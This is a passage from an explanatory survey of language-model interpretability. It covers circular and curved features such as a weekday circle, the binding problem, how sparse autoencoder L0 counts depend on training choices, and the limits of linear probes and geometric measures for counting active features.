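An intervention can help choose between these counts. When the researchers removed everything except the two coordinates from the city vectors, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, but when they removed just the coordinates, it fell to 22%. The network therefore computes mainly with two quantities, so two is the more useful count for this task. The researchers call features like these coordinates value-coding, and features that only record whether something is there presence-coding.

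### Features that fill a plane

Under the rule in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, because the days lie on a circle and the two coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent. The paper proposes a version of superposition in which an activation vector is a sum of a few such features, each in its own small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

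The researchers also tested whether models use these circles. They asked two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly, but of the 49 questions about weekdays, Mistral got only 31 right and Llama 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of that activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another question, so the circle alone carried most of what the models needed. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

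If the planes have random orientations, a point on a circle of radius 1 disturbs other readings about as much as one ordinary feature at full strength, although its plane takes up two dimensions. With k other features active at a width of d, the point's own reading has an error of about √(k/d) in each of its two coordinates. For 50 other features and a width of 4,096, the error typically turns the reading by about 6 degrees, which is small enough to distinguish a few positions. Seven evenly spaced days are 51 degrees apart, so the readout would choose the wrong day less than once in 10,000 readings. For twelve months, 30 degrees apart, it would be wrong about 2% of the time.

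A circle could also hold values between the days. Mistral's activations for "very early on Monday" lie slightly towards Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. The 2024 researchers took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

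They also tested whether the shift affects the model's predictions, using prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to be a separate feature, almost perpendicular to the weekday plane.

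Sentences that gave two days equal weight didn't fill the gaps between days either. The activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. Small changes to the activation had the least effect on later layers when it was near one of the seven days, and more when it was between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. They note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

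The weekday plane counts as one feature by the 2024 rule, as two if each dimension is a feature, and as seven if each day is. The number active at once is one or two, depending on the rule. None of these counts is wrong, but they can't be compared, and a total over many features depends on which rule the researcher uses.

### Quantities along a curve

A quantity with many values is harder to fit on a circle. With 100 values on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring values are only 0.06 apart, which is less than the noise from 50 active features. A curve that winds through more dimensions can keep them further apart. For example, three circles in six dimensions can represent the same value, with the second turning three times as fast as the first and the third nine times as fast. The slow circle gives the approximate value and the fast ones separate its neighbours. If no vector may be longer than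 1, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement of 100 values | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.02 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.06 |
| Curve made of three circles | 6 | 0.34 |
| A separate perpendicular direction for each value | 100 | 1.41 |

Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues that found language models represent some quantities along curved shapes, though it isn't known how common these are. A curve can represent one quantity while spanning several dimensions, so a method that looks for single directions can divide it into as many features as its dictionary allows. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* argues that sparse autoencoders do something similar. To keep the number of active directions low, they tend to learn many similar directions within one subspace, each covering part of it. The researchers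 had to group similar directions to find the weekday circle.

### Features that belong to objects

All of these features describe the input as a whole. A scene with several objects also needs a record of which property belongs to which object. Suppose one activation vector has to describe a red square and a blue circle, and the layer has a direction for each of the four properties. With all four active, the vector is

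a(red) + a(square) + a(blue) + a(circle)

If a layer adds together separate features for colour and shape, a blue square and a red circle produce exactly the same sum as a red square and a blue circle. No readout can distinguish the two scenes, however wide the layer is and however precise its numbers are. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Recording which colour goes with which shape would take only one bit for two objects and about 22 bits for ten objects with different colours and shapes.

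One solution is to add features for combinations. With "red square" and "blue circle" active as well, the vector describes the scene correctly, but it has six active features instead of four. The dictionary also grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, and adding ten sizes makes 1,000. The layer can't compute the combinations from the four properties alone, because "red AND circle" is just as true of this scene as "red AND square". The network has to compute them earlier, while the two objects are still in separate vectors.

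Another solution is to use separate directions for "red, first object" and "red, second object". Four active features are then enough, but the dictionary needs a full copy of every property for each object it can hold. Adding a general "first object" tag to the sum doesn't help, because the sum doesn't record which properties the tag goes with.

Tags do work when the properties sit at different tokens, and so in different vectors, as they usually do in a language model. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large models from the Pythia and LLaMA families mark an entity and its attribute with matching vectors, called binding IDs. When they changed these vectors, the models matched entities with different attributes. Each token needs only one extra active feature for its tag. But the tags lie in a continuous subspace, and those close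 together are harder for the model to distinguish. The number of objects a model can keep apart may therefore depend on its tags as well as on how many features are active in any one vector.

Campbell and colleagues argued in 2024 that the binding problem explains a weakness of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models they tested could describe complicated photographs but often failed to count or locate a few simple objects. People make similar mistakes when they see a scene too briefly to look at each object in turn. The comparison with people is plausible, but it is based on behaviour, and a model could also miscount because of how it encodes images or because of its training data. The error rates are also weak evidence about current models, because the tests used models from 2024.

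| Kind of feature | What it costs | Earlier assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| On/off | About 15 bits each, for 100 active out of a million | None |
| Graded | 8 more bits for 256 strengths; for a linear readout, a quarter as many active features each time the permitted error halves | Every active feature has strength 1 |
| Correlated | Fewer bits and dimensions for familiar combinations, more errors on unusual ones | Features turn on independently |
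| Filling a plane | Two dimensions, but about the interference of one feature | Each feature has one direction |
| Along a curve | More dimensions for finer distinctions | The features form a definite list that can be counted |
| Bound to an object | Extra active features for combinations or tags, or a copy of the dictionary for each object | The set of active features fully describes the input |

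## Counting active features in language models

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers estimate both what the features are and how many are active from the model's activation vectors. Most published counts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers call these directions latents rather than features, because they may not match the features that the language model uses. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents with nonzero activations on one token. L0 depends heavily on choices the experimenter makes before training, though people often quote it as the number of features active at once.

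### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector x at a time. Its encoder gives every latent a score, which is the inner product of x with a learned vector plus a learned constant. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score zᵢ by that latent's direction vᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

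Here m is the number of latents. Training the SAE adjusts its encoder and decoder to reduce the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, with no prior information about which features exist. This usually takes hundreds of millions of tokens or more.

Early SAEs enforced sparsity by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of all the scores. Suppose a feature has strength t, and its latent has score z, points in the right direction and overlaps with nothing else. The loss is then (t − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = t − λ/2, or at zero if t is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets a score of 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 gets a score of zero. If 100 active features had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 80 of them would get nonzero scores. With λ = 1, only about 50 would, even though the language model is the same.

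*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage and lets the experimenter set the L0 directly. BatchTopK, a later variant, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens while the average stays fixed. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and passes any score above it unchanged. The experimenter controls the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE indirectly, through the strength of a penalty.

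The sparsity rule can change the count. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, varying only the sparsity rule. Switching from the penalty to TopK cut the L0 from around 150 to 50, and the reconstructions were as good or better.

### The published counts

The best-known figures date from 2024, when Anthropic described SAEs with up to 34 million latents, trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes Anthropic's report that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and contrasts this with an older rule of thumb of 20 to 100 "for most models". OpenAI's largest SAE (Gao et al.) had 16 million latents and was trained on a late layer of GPT-4.

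Newer suites cover more layers and offer a choice of L0. Google's Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3. Files in its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* release have labels such as "l0_small", so users can choose the L0 as well as the layer and dictionary size. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on all the layers of a model together in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the same layer at five L0 settings from 80 to 320 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a pseudonymous and unreviewed release from 2026, has by far the highest L0.

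| Model and layer | Width (d) | Latents | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer (2024) | unpublished | 1M, 4M and 34M | under 300 | – |
| GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through (2024) | unpublished | 16M | fixed in advance | roughly 70–80%, from a fitted formula |
| Llama-3.1-8B, every layer (2024) | 4,096 | 32K and 128K | about 50 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers in one SAE (2025) | 2,304 | 147,456 | 32 | 79% |
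| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 (2026) | 2,304 | 73,728 | 80–320 | 85% at an L0 of 160 |
| Gemma 3, every layer | varies | 16K to 262K | 30–60 at the medium setting | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B, layer 8 (2026) | 1,536 | 49,152 | 1,151 | 97% |

The counts range from 32 to 1,151, and the differences don't follow model size. In the last row, the number of active latents (the L0) is 1,151, three quarters of the layer's width of 1,536. Any 1,536 independent directions can reconstruct every vector in that layer exactly, so a 97% reconstruction from 1,151 latents is unimpressive. Gao and colleagues warn that reconstruction becomes trivial as the L0 approaches the layer's width.

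Dictionary size can also overstate how many latents an SAE uses. Many latents in a large SAE are "dead", which usually means that they haven't been active once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million latents were alive, compared with 93% of their own 16 million.

Papers also define the explained share differently. Most divide the squared error by the variance of the activations, but He and colleagues divide it by the squared length of the vector, which includes the part that is the same on every token. If that constant part made up half the squared length, an SAE that left 20% of the variance unexplained would score 90% on their measure instead of 80%.

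### Fewer latents from a larger dictionary

For their GPT-4 SAEs, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the unexplained share of the variance from the dictionary size m and the active count k:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

It gives these values:

| L0 (k) | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
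| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| 256 | 30% | 21% | 17% |
| 512 | 27% | 19% | 16% |

An SAE with 131,072 latents needs 256 of them active to leave 30% unexplained. One with 16.8 million latents describes the same activations equally well by this measure with only 32 active, an eighth as many. The two right-hand columns extrapolate the fit well past the dictionaries it mostly came from, so the exact factor is uncertain. But a larger dictionary clearly needs fewer active latents, because its latents are more specific and each can cover what takes several in a smaller dictionary.

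Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with an L0 of 1, but that count would give no information about the model's features.

Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to decide how many latents should be active. Gao and colleagues' other measures gave conflicting results. Raising the L0 made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens. But it also made it easier to find latents that matched known properties, such as sentiment, and deleting a single latent had narrower effects on the model's output. These trends did not hold when the L0 came close to the width.

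### Is there a correct L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in 2025, that L0 cannot be chosen freely, because an SAE with the wrong value learns the wrong features. Their smallest test used artificial activations with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input. One of the five tended to occur with each of the other four.

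An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE started at exactly the right directions but moved away from them when trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each picked up some of the common feature's direction. In data where the common feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents for those four features picked up a negative amount of its direction.

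Training moves an SAE with too few active latents away from a correct dictionary, because mixing features in one latent can reduce the error. Suppose French and code have perpendicular directions, both are present at strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent. A correct French latent reproduces French but misses code, for a squared error of 1. Tilting that latent by adding a tenth of the code direction and rescaling to length 1 reduces the error to about 0.80. On a text with French alone, the tilt causes an error of only 0.01.

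A small tilt removes error in proportion to its size and adds error in proportion to the square of its size, so some tilt lowers the average error no matter how rarely the SAE has to leave code out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that when the L0 is too low, a correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary, wherever it starts.

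The proof covers a simplified TopK SAE without constants, where the pressure is always towards positive mixing. The negative mixing in the experiments may come from the constant vector b. If b adds a little of the common feature to every reconstruction, latents for inputs that lack this feature can lower the error by subtracting it. In a language model, this would produce latents like one of the paper's examples, a French poetry latent that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

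An L0 that is too high causes a different problem, because a bad dictionary can then have as low a squared error as a good one. For instance, one latent could stand for French plus a little code and another for French minus a little code, and together they would rebuild French exactly. This takes two latents instead of one, but the extra latent doesn't increase the squared error if the SAE has latents to spare.

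A larger test used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 18, it learned many correctly but mixed up others, and at 5, every latent was a mixture. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting error against L0, which would make the correct dictionary look worse.

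The damage from a low L0 is also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training ended with the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

### Estimating the right value in a real model

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions as a proxy. Latents that contain some of the same common feature overlap more than they should. Two latents that each contain 0.3 of it overlap by an extra 0.09, while random directions in a layer 2,304 wide typically overlap by about 0.02. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true value of 11 active features.

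They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As they lowered the L0, the overlap stayed fairly low until the L0 reached about 200, then rose sharply. They also ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a handful of latents can predict a labelled property of the text, and performance peaked near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 with BatchTopK and 250 to 300 with JumpReLU, and they recommend 200 to 250 for that layer. Most of the SAEs they list from Neuronpedia, a public collection, have an L0 below 100.

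The agreement between overlap and probing is decent evidence that an L0 of 50 is too low for these SAEs, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. Some of the overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the proxy to rule out clearly wrong values, not to find an exact one. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single setting is right for the whole dictionary. They used one dictionary size for these tests, so the best value could well be different for an SAE with millions of latents.

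An L0 of 200 is also well above the theoretical estimate for the simplest readouts. An SAE's encoder is a thresholded readout, and for 32,768 random directions at this width, the Gaussian estimate of the expected number of false alarms reaches one when about 36 equally strong features are active. Either the real directions and strengths are much more favourable than the estimate assumes, or many of the 200 latents don't correspond to separately readable features.

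### Splitting, absorption and invented combinations

Even with a sensible L0, latents may not correspond one-to-one with features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general latent from a smaller one, such as a latent for dogs, with several specific latents, perhaps one for each breed. This may not change the L0, since a text about a poodle still activates one latent. But if the SAE also keeps the general latent, the same text activates two. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting a single feature of the network in this way. But He and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that the larger ones do find new features, so splitting isn't always an artefact.

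Absorption lowers the count. Every poodle is a dog, so an SAE can add the dog direction to its poodle latent and stop using the dog latent on texts about poodles. The reconstruction stays the same with one fewer active latent, even though the language model may have both features active. The dog latent then responds to dogs except poodles. Burget describes a possible case in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a latent labelled "Rwanda" didn't respond to the word "Rwanda". Google trained Gemma Scope 2 with the Matryoshka method, which makes nested parts of the dictionary reconstruct the input on their own and seems to reduce absorption.

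An SAE can also invent latents for combinations of features. If French and code often occur together, one latent for "French with code" replaces two separate latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite 2024 work by Till that describes SAEs becoming sparser by inventing features.

Splitting can make L0 larger than the number of active features, k, and absorption and invented combinations can make it smaller, so L0 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on k. Nobody has measured the size of these effects across a whole dictionary.

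### The part that the latents don't explain

In the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, about 15% of the variance remained unexplained with 160 latents active. If the missing features were as strong as the average latent, about 28 more would account for the remaining variance. If they were a third as strong, it would take about 250, because each would contribute only a ninth as much variance. The total number of active features therefore depends mostly on how many weak ones there are, which the reconstruction error doesn't measure.

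A bigger dictionary may not get rid of the remainder. The fitted formula leaves 16% to 20% unexplained even with unlimited latents, and Gao and colleagues needed a term for this remainder to fit their data well. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues found that part of the error may be nonlinear, so more directions wouldn't capture it.

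The model's predictions depend on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which is how much of the damage from deleting the layer's activations the reconstruction repairs. But deleting them does so much damage that nearly any reconstruction gets a high score.

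The dictionaries miss some ordinary knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Burget reports that Anthropic found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE. Anthropic thought its dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to contain every feature.

Weak activations also complicate the count. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, latents were most specific when strongly active and often responded to loosely related text when weakly active. Burget considers them reliable only above roughly 30–40% of their maximum strength, and few activations are that strong. L0 counts weak and strong activations equally. Excluding the weak ones wouldn't necessarily help, because strength is a poor guide to importance. In one example from Anthropic's report, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the output the most.

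### Counting across layers

All these figures are for one layer, and adding them up across layers could count the same feature repeatedly. The residual stream carries information forward, so Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. They tested this by training a single SAE on all the layers of a model, using the same dictionary and 32 active latents per token at each layer. In a 24-layer model, that makes 768 activations per token, which would come from little more than 32 different latents if latents stayed on, or from 768 if every layer used new ones.

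On a single prompt, many latents were active at only one layer. The layer depended on the text, so over millions of tokens the same latents were active at many layers. The spread of their activity across layers was about a hundred times as large over many tokens as for one token. Larger models had more latents that stayed active over several layers.

This is odd, because the activation vectors at neighbouring layers are similar. The model may store the same information along slightly different directions at each layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by translating each layer into the terms of the last layer, but it made little difference. The sparsity rule may also exaggerate small changes. If only the 32 highest-scoring latents count as active, a latent ranked 32nd at one layer can drop to 33rd at the next and no longer be counted, even though its score hardly changed.

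Neither adding L0 values across layers nor quoting one layer's value gives the number of features a model has active for a token. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders, which read four layers at once and represent all four with one set of latents. This avoids counting a persistent feature four times, but the count still depends on the sparsity chosen for the crosscoders.

### Dictionaries of random directions

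Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the latents reflect the model's features at all. They trained SAEs in which part of the dictionary stayed random. In one version, the latents' directions were random and fixed, and only the encoder was trained. Another version fixed a random encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

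If the standard tests detect real features, a normal SAE should beat these easily. The reported scores are close:

| Test | Constrained SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Part of the explanation is that there are more than 10⁴⁹⁰ ways to choose 160 latents out of 73,728, so even an SAE with arbitrary directions can fit almost any vector fairly well. A good reconstruction with a modest L0 therefore doesn't prove that the model itself adds up 160 features.

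The soft-frozen SAEs still have plenty of room to learn, however, so "random" is too strong a word for them. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any other direction that training favours, whereas unrelated directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions overlap by only about 0.02. The gap in reconstruction is also larger than it looks, because the constrained SAEs left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the normal ones.

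The same researchers also ran a test with known features, and its results are harder to explain away. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, while the other three types found almost none (BatchTopK found three features) despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

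This limits how far the findings of *Sparse but Wrong* generalize. Its main tests used perpendicular features, and the correct L0 was enough to find them. Here the features overlapped heavily, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed even with the correct L0. The conditions were harsh, since the layer had exactly 100 dimensions and even a sparse search for 20 features out of 3,200 needs a width of order 100, ignoring constant factors. But TopK succeeded, so the data did contain enough information.

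When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, TopK SAEs found 43% of the features and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all from the most frequent. An SAE can miss most features and still find much of what is active at any moment, because a small share of features accounts for much of the activity. In this experiment, the most frequent 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activity, or 11 of the 20 features active on an average input, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. However, if an SAE found only the most frequent 8% and had 20 active latents, about nine of those latents would match no real feature but would still count towards the L0.

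### Why some researchers still use the counts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute many disappointing SAE results to an L0 that was too low, which experimenters can fix. Their experiment with JumpReLU is the best support for the idea that a count can be discovered and not just chosen. In the artificial data, the L0 stayed near the true value of 11 as they varied the strength of the penalty over a wide range. A similar plateau in SAEs trained on language models would be much better evidence than a reconstruction score, if it stayed at the same L0 as the dictionary grew. So far the clear plateau is in the artificial data, where the features were perpendicular.

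SAEs also seem to pick up something the model has learned, since the extra interference that Borobia and colleagues measured nearly disappeared when the model's weights were random. Shi and colleagues take the criticisms seriously but still conclude that latents are useful for detecting and changing specific things in particular settings. Those uses don't require an accurate count of active features, since a latent for French can work well whether 50 or 500 others are active.

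Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the SAE software library SAELens, was more cautious in a comment on Burget's post. He wrote that the "true L0" could be very high, or the weak latents could contribute too little to matter, and that nobody had done the careful study needed to tell which. Two years later, the published values differ more than they did then.

Comparisons within one setup are more reliable than absolute counts. With BatchTopK or JumpReLU, the number of active latents can differ between tokens, so a researcher can test whether one kind of text activates more latents than another under the same dictionary and thresholds. The absolute count is the size of one good sparse description of the activations, given a particular dictionary and tolerance for error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 200 to 250 is probably the best-supported count for a middle layer of a small model.

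L0 is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't measure capacity, even if every latent is a real feature. It would be the same whether the layer was close to its limit or could handle ten times as many active features. Finding the limit requires adding active features until the readings or the model's answers start to go wrong.

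## What probes and geometry can measure

Linear probes can provide such readings without an SAE. The experimenter chooses the properties in advance, such as "this text is in French", so it is clear what each probe should detect. Geometric measures don't need named properties, because they use only the spread of the activation vectors or the angles between directions. Most of the numbers from both methods describe d or m, not k, although people quote them as measures of capacity.

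### Training a probe

To train a French probe, a researcher runs a model on texts labelled "French" or "not French" and saves one activation vector x per text from the same layer. The probe computes a score ⟨b, x⟩ + c, and training adjusts b and c to make the score positive for French texts and negative for the others. The usual method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes. A penalty on the length of b makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training texts. The researcher chooses this penalty's strength using one group of held-out texts and reports the accuracy on another.

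Accuracy alone is misleading for rare features. If 1% of texts mention a dog, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time. A fair test measures how often the probe detects the feature when it is present and how often it raises a false alarm when it is absent. With 1,000 probes that each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, a typical text triggers about ten false alarms.

### From many probes to a count

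The simplest way to count features is to train a probe for each of many properties and count the probes that work. This estimates m, because each probe only has to work on typical inputs, even if those inputs activate few features. Shi and colleagues define a similar measure called the packing degree. It is the number of features that a single readout can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the width. They describe these features as "simultaneously usable", but the layer that stores French and code as an opposite pair has a packing degree of 2 and can keep only one of them active at a time.

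Estimating k requires a different test, one with a list of known features and control over which of them are active together. After training the probes and fixing their weights, the researcher activates 1, 2, 5, 10 or more features at once and plots the share of correct readings against the number of active features. The combinations have to be balanced, because if French and code always occur together in training, the French probe may partly detect code. The plot also depends on whether success is counted for each probe separately or only when all probes are right. If 100 probes are each right on 99% of inputs and their errors are independent, all 100 are right on only 37% of inputs.

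Borobia and colleagues ran a test like this on small networks with 50 to 400 ReLU neurons and, in the main experiments, twice as many features as neurons. They activated random sets of k features and recorded how often a thresholded linear readout of the neurons identified exactly the right set. The training and test data used different sets, so the readout couldn't succeed by memorising combinations. They summarised each accuracy curve by the largest tested k up to which accuracy stayed at 95% or higher.

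The training loss made the biggest difference. In networks trained on squared error, neither the output layer nor the probes reached 95% even for a single active feature. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error did much better, as in the compressed-computation experiments.

The researchers also used the feature directions to calculate a worst-case limit on the number of active features. No linear threshold can detect a feature if some average of activation vectors with the feature on equals some average of vectors with it off, because a linear reading of an average equals the average of the readings. For each feature, an optimisation program finds the smallest number of active features that makes these averages equal. In networks with 400 neurons and 800 features, trained on the fourth power, the limit for the worst feature averaged 10.5, so a typical network could read any set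 of ten active features but not every set of eleven. For untrained random directions, the limit was 8.9. These networks are far smaller than a language model's layers, and they were trained on graded inputs, while the test used features that were either on or off.

No equivalent curve seems to exist for a language model. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues that probed the Pythia models for more than a hundred yes-or-no properties, but it measured where each property was readable, not how many were readable at once. The full test would be difficult to run on a language model. A text that mentions twenty things spreads them over many tokens, so they may never be active in the same vector. Features without a probe are active too, so the horizontal axis would show how many known features the researcher had added, not the total number active.

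### When a probe can fit anything

A 1965 result by Thomas Cover shows how easily a probe can succeed by chance. If a set has no more points than dimensions and the points are in general position (here, no point is a weighted sum of the others), a flat boundary through the origin can separate them under any labelling. A probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit 3,000 labelled texts perfectly even if the labels are random. The share of labellings that are separable falls to exactly half at 8,192 points, twice the number of dimensions, and to less than one in 10¹⁶ at 9,000 points.

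Testing a probe on held-out texts can reveal that it has only fitted labels assigned by coin flip, because its accuracy there will be about 50%, but it can't reveal that the probe has memorised words. For example, a probe trained to identify nouns in texts containing 3,000 common words could memorise a separate answer for each word and still do well on new texts, because the same words appear there.

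Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in all texts, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on the control task. A noun probe with 97% accuracy is unconvincing if the control probe reaches 90%, and much more convincing if the control probe reaches 60%.

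Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Counting readable features would require a matching control for every probe, with the same words and the same share of positive labels.

### Features that a random layer provides

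Control tasks don't catch every way of overcounting, because a probe can read some properties from a layer that has learned nothing. Hänni and colleagues prove this for the AND of every pair of features. In their example, each neuron has a random positive or negative weight for every feature and no bias. To read "French AND code", the probe adds the outputs of neurons whose French and code weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

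With weights drawn from a standard Gaussian and no other features active, the average outputs are:

| Active features | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only French is active, the code weights have no effect, so the two groups have the same average. When French and code are both active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The readout divides the difference between the averages by 0.47. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the typical error after this scaling is about 0.04 when only French is active. It rises to about a third of the signal when ten features are active, so at this width the free ANDs are reliable only when few features are active.

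A layer with 1,000 features could therefore have 499,500 readable pairwise ANDs that no later layer uses. An input with five active features has ten true pairwise ANDs, so counting every readable property would give 15 instead of 5. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain a 2024 finding by Marks that probes could read arbitrary XORs of concepts ("one or the other, but not both") from language models. A control task can't detect the problem, since the AND is a real property of the input and the probe generalises correctly. Training the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights is a better check. If a property is equally readable from that copy, its readability isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

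### Features that a probe misses

Probes can also miss features that are present. A linear probe does badly on the French and code pair, but a ReLU readout recovers it. The worst-case bound of Garg and colleagues limits linear probes in any large dictionary.

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could recover some of these features, but it can also memorise more and might compute the property itself from other information in the layer. If such a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model's next layer might need several steps to extract it.

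Training a probe may not find a good linear readout even when one exists. In all ten of Borobia and colleagues' networks with 400 neurons trained on the fourth power, the network's own output layer could handle two more active features than the best fitted probe. The output layer is a linear readout of the same neurons, so fitting a probe could have produced exactly those weights. They also scored better on the data used to choose between probes. Either the search was too coarse, or the usual training losses lead to a different solution from the one that identifies the most sets correctly.

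On untrained random directions, the fitted probes beat the standard readout by 2.6 active features, so this wasn't a general weakness of the fitting method. A probe count can therefore be too low by an amount that depends on how the network was trained, and comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't remove the error.

### How many dimensions the activations use

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activation vectors spreads over. The researcher finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary independently, and the variance along each. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is

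(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. It would be 3 if the variances were equal and 1 if only one of them were nonzero.

The participation ratio cannot exceed d, so it measures how much of the width the activations use and provides little information about m or k. If a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million equally frequent, independent features along random directions, its participation ratio is about 4,080 whether an average input has 25 active features or 100. Activating more features multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

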